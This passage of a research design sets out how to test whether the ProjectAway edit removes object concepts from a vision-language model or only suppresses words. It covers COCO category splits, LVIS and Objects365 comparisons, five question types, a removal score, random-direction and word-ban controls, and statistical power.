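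The researchers would use the 60 tuned categories to choose the best layers, strength and confidence cutoff, then record these values and leave them fixed. Many photographs show objects from several categories, so a picture chosen for its dog may also show a fork, which belongs to the held-out group. It is safest to leave such pictures out of the tuning. If that discards too many, the researchers can keep them but ignore the held-out objects when scoring the settings. An edit such as DARE, which also learns its directions from data, would need three separate groups of categories, one for learning directions, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.

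Research on few-shot object detection already uses a 60/20 split of COCO. *Attention-disentangled Uniform Orthogonal Feature Space Optimization for Few-shot Object Detection* (2025), for example, holds out the 20 categories that COCO shares with an older dataset, PASCAL VOC. These include cats, buses and sofas, which are among the most familiar objects, so they would make an easy test of transfer. *A Large-scale Attribute Dataset for Zero-shot Learning* (2018) argues that no single split is reliable, and rotates five groups of classes, each with a fifth of the classes from every broader kind. The equivalent for COCO would be four groups of 20, each with about a quarter of the animals, vehicles, furniture and so on. The researchers would repeat the tuning four times, holding out a different group each time.

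The test categories would be new to the edit but not to the model, because an edit cannot remove a concept the model lacks. The researchers should therefore drop any category that the unedited model often fails to recognise. In zero-shot learning, by contrast, a test is invalid if the model has already seen the test classes. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) found that 6 of the 72 test classes in one standard split were also in ImageNet, the dataset used to pretrain the models.

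### Objects and photographs outside COCO

Even a perfect result on the held-out 20 would apply only to objects like those in COCO. Lin and colleagues chose COCO's categories by voting on 272 candidates while balancing the numbers of animals, vehicles and other kinds, so the categories are not a random sample of the objects that people photograph.

LVIS and Objects365 can separate the effect of new categories from the effect of new photographs. Most other datasets change both at once, which makes a drop in performance hard to explain. *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) labels COCO's photographs with more than a thousand categories, so it supplies new objects in familiar pictures. Objects365 has categories that include COCO's (*Multimodal Deep Learning*, 2023), so it supplies familiar objects in new pictures.

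| | COCO photographs | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned categories | COCO labels | Objects365 |
| Held-out COCO categories | COCO labels | Objects365 |
| Categories outside COCO | LVIS | Objects365 and Open Images |

Cells in the same column differ only in category, and cells in the same row differ mainly in their photographs. If the edit worked on violins in COCO's pictures but failed on dogs in Objects365's, the problem would be the pictures.

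Someone has to check the overlap between category lists by hand. All 80 COCO categories have a counterpart in LVIS, and some other LVIS categories are kinds of COCO object, such as canoe, which is a kind of boat. For Open Images, the researchers could start from *nocaps* (2018), which manually matched COCO's categories to Open Images classes. Very rare objects are no use for measuring a rate. *Equalization Loss v2* (2020) reports that the categories LVIS labels "rare", out of 1,203 in the current version, appear in at most ten training images each, so a minimum of 50 pictures per category would exclude them.

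Missing labels are a bigger problem. If LVIS does not list a violin for a picture, the picture may still contain one. Gupta and colleagues give each category a set of images that certainly contain the object and another set that certainly do not, with no guarantee about the rest. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports 562,347 human-verified labels for absent classes across 125,436 test images, or between four and five per image. This is enough for yes/no questions, because researchers can limit their questions to objects whose absence someone has verified. A free caption can mention anything, so people would have to check every apparent hallucination.

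COCO's labels also need checking. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the COCO images behind the POPE questions and found that label errors were unevenly spread across POPE's subsets. Correcting them noticeably changed the model rankings.

### Five ways to ask about the same object

The hallucination version of the edit needs pictures in which the object is absent but the unedited model mentions it. Only pictures that contain the object can show whether the edit removed the model's ability to recognise it, because a model that doesn't mention a dog in an empty street may still be able to recognise one.

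For each picture, the researchers would keep the edit the same and vary the task. The last column gives the expected result if the edit only stops the model from writing "dog" and its synonyms.

| Task | Question about a photograph of two dogs | Expected effect of a word ban |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning | "Describe this image." | No "dog", but perhaps "two animals" |
| Yes/no | "Is there a dog in this image?" | Still "yes" |
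| Counting | "How many dogs are there?" | Still "two" |
| Pointing | "Give the coordinates of a dog." | Still correct |
| Indirect question | "Could anything in this picture bark?" | Still "yes" |

Li and colleagues used the first two tasks, which are the easiest for a shallow edit to pass. For counting, the researchers should use pictures with only a few instances and recount them, because *TIDE* (2020) notes that COCO did not require its annotators to mark every instance and that crowds are often not flagged as such. For pointing, an answer is correct if the coordinates fall inside the object's outline, but a guess at the middle of the picture will often hit a large object.

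Indirect questions have a similar weakness, since a model may infer a dog from a lead and a bowl. To measure this guesswork, the researchers can paint the dog out of the photograph and ask the unedited model the same question. BEAF already contains such pairs for COCO objects, and LVIS's outlines would help to make more. For each task, the score would then be

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{absent}}}$$

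where *A* is the share of answers that correctly report the object. The three values come from the unedited model, the edited model, and the unedited model with the object painted out. An *R* of 0 means that the edit had no effect, and an *R* of 1 means that the model answers as if the object were not there.

Suppose the unedited model mentions the dog in 95% of captions, the edited model in 10%, and the unedited model in 2% when the dog has been painted out. Then *R* is 85/93, or 0.91. For the question about barking, suppose the corresponding figures are 90%, 85% and 30%, where the last is high because the lead often shows that there was a dog. Then *R* is 5/60, or 0.08. The edit removes most mentions of the dog from captions, but the model still uses the dog to answer questions, so this is suppression.

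An edit could also score well by ruining the model's answers in general. One of the rival methods Li and colleagues tested often made the model refuse to describe the picture at all, and a refusal would score well because it doesn't mention a dog. The experiment therefore needs the same scores for the other objects in each picture and for similar objects in other pictures, such as wolves and cats.

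Finally, they should train new probes, both linear and non-linear, on the edited image tokens, with the controls from the previous section.

### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

The unedited model is the baseline for every score. If it samples its words, repeated runs also show how often a caption changes without any edit.

A random direction, the control missing from the ProjectAway paper, tests whether any disturbance of the same size would remove the object. The sizes need matching carefully. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost every token, so projecting it away would change very little and the control would be too weak. The researchers should instead subtract as much as the real edit does. If *r* is a random direction of length one, every token with a positive dot product with the object's vector *t* becomes

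$$k' = k - \alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert}\,r$$

They would average the results over several random directions.

Subtracting the vector for another object, scaled in the same way, is a stricter control. All vectors for words share some features, and subtracting those might be enough to disrupt a caption. If the vector for "umbrella" removes dogs as effectively as the vector for "dog" does, the edit has little to do with dogs. The vector for "cat" is a finer test, because it might remove dogs by removing features the two animals share.

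The word ban is the comparison for pure suppression. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) found that simple prompts and filters can match fine-tuning on tests of unlearning in text models, and they called for tests that better distinguish the two. The five tasks should make that distinction for a ban on one word. If ProjectAway's scores resemble the ban's, with a high *R* for captions and low values elsewhere, then it has only suppressed the object, even though it changes the model's representations. A more elaborate filter could also answer "no" to every question about dogs, so the indirect questions matter most. Asking the questions in another language as well would take little work. When Li and colleagues translated their questions into Chinese, their edit's success on yes/no questions fell by about 5%.

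### How many categories the study needs

Suppose the edit removes an average of 86% of objects in the 60 tuned categories and 70% in the 20 held-out ones (these numbers are invented). Removal rates will vary between categories, plausibly with a standard deviation of 20 points. No one has published that spread for ProjectAway, but Jiang and colleagues report how often the logit lens identifies the right category in a patch, and those rates have a standard deviation of about 20 points across 78 categories.

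Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent averages as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For 60 and 20 categories with a spread *s*, this is

$$SE = s\sqrt{\frac{1}{60}+\frac{1}{20}} = 20 \times 0.258 \approx 5.2$$

The 16-point gap is about three times its standard error, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 26 points. The study would have roughly an 87% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

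With 75 tuned categories and 5 held-out ones, the standard error is 20√(1/75 + 1/5), or about 9.2 points. The interval now runs from about −2 to 34, so the same gap could be chance, and the study would miss a real gap of that size more often than not. Even this interval may be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal distribution usually understate uncertainty in small samples. If the researchers assign categories to groups at random, they can avoid this problem by reshuffling the "tuned" and "held-out" labels many times and counting how often the reshuffled labels produce a gap at least as large as the observed one.

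More photographs would not make up for a shortage of categories. With 50 pictures per category and a removal rate of 70%, chance in the choice of pictures moves a category's rate by about 6.5 points, which explains only a small part of the 20-point spread between categories. Using 500 pictures per category would almost eliminate that part but would lower the standard error of the gap only from 5.2 to about 4.9 points, because the rest of the spread comes from real differences between categories such as toilets, forks and people.

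An analysis that treated every picture as independent would miss this. It would count 3,000 tuned and 1,000 held-out pictures and report a standard error of 1.6 points, less than a third of the correct figure. With only five held-out categories, it would report 3.0 points and call the gap highly significant. The classical correction, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested on language-model benchmarks, multiplies the variance by

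$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of pictures per category and *ρ* is the share of the variance that lies between categories. Here *ρ* is about 0.17, so the factor is about 9, and the 1,000 held-out pictures are worth about 107 independent ones.

Qiu measured the same effect in maths problems. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems were built from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they were built from 10. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the 10-template scores contained the true score only 51% of the time.

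Rotating the four groups allows a more sensitive comparison. Each category is held out once and tuned three times, so the researchers can compare its removal rate when held out with its rate when tuned, which cancels out lasting differences between categories such as toilets and forks. If the change had a standard deviation of 10 points across categories, treating all 80 as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points. This is too low because the 80 changes depend on only four sets of settings, and one bad choice of layer would affect a whole group. The researchers should therefore also report the four groups separately.

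### Reading the results

If the researchers find no significant gap, the edit may still fail to generalise, because a small study can miss a large gap. They should decide in advance the largest gap they would tolerate, say 10 points, and claim that the edit generalises only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With 60 and 20 categories, even an observed gap of zero would have a confidence interval of about 10 points either way, so a single split could barely support the claim, and the rotated comparison would be more likely to support it.

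In the table, "erased" means an *R* close to 1. The first three rows describe failed controls, which would undermine any conclusion in the rows below them.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Random directions of the same size erase the object about as well | The effect comes from disturbing the model, not from the object's direction |
| Another object's vector erases it about as well | The edit acts on something the two words share, such as "animal" |
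| Other objects in the picture disappear too | The edit damages the model, so the study cannot show whether it removes the concept |
| Erased in all five tasks, for all groups of categories and both sources of photographs, and new probes find nothing above their baseline | General removal, as far as these tests can detect |
| Erased in captions for all groups of categories, but not in the other tasks | General suppression |
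| Erased in all five tasks for tuned categories, but much less for held-out ones | Narrow removal at most, with settings that suit the tuned categories |
| Erased in captions for tuned categories only | Narrow suppression |
| Erased in captions and yes/no answers, but not in counting, pointing or indirect questions | Suppression that also covers direct questions about the object |
| Erased in all five tasks, but new probes still detect the object above their baseline | The model no longer uses the information in these tasks, but the edited tokens still contain it |
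| Works for held-out COCO categories, but not for LVIS categories in the same photographs | The edit transfers only to objects like those in COCO |
| Works for every group of categories in COCO photographs, but not for the same categories elsewhere | The edit depends on the source of the photographs |
| Hallucinated objects disappear, but real ones remain even with settings chosen to erase them | The edit can correct captions, but it does not remove concepts |
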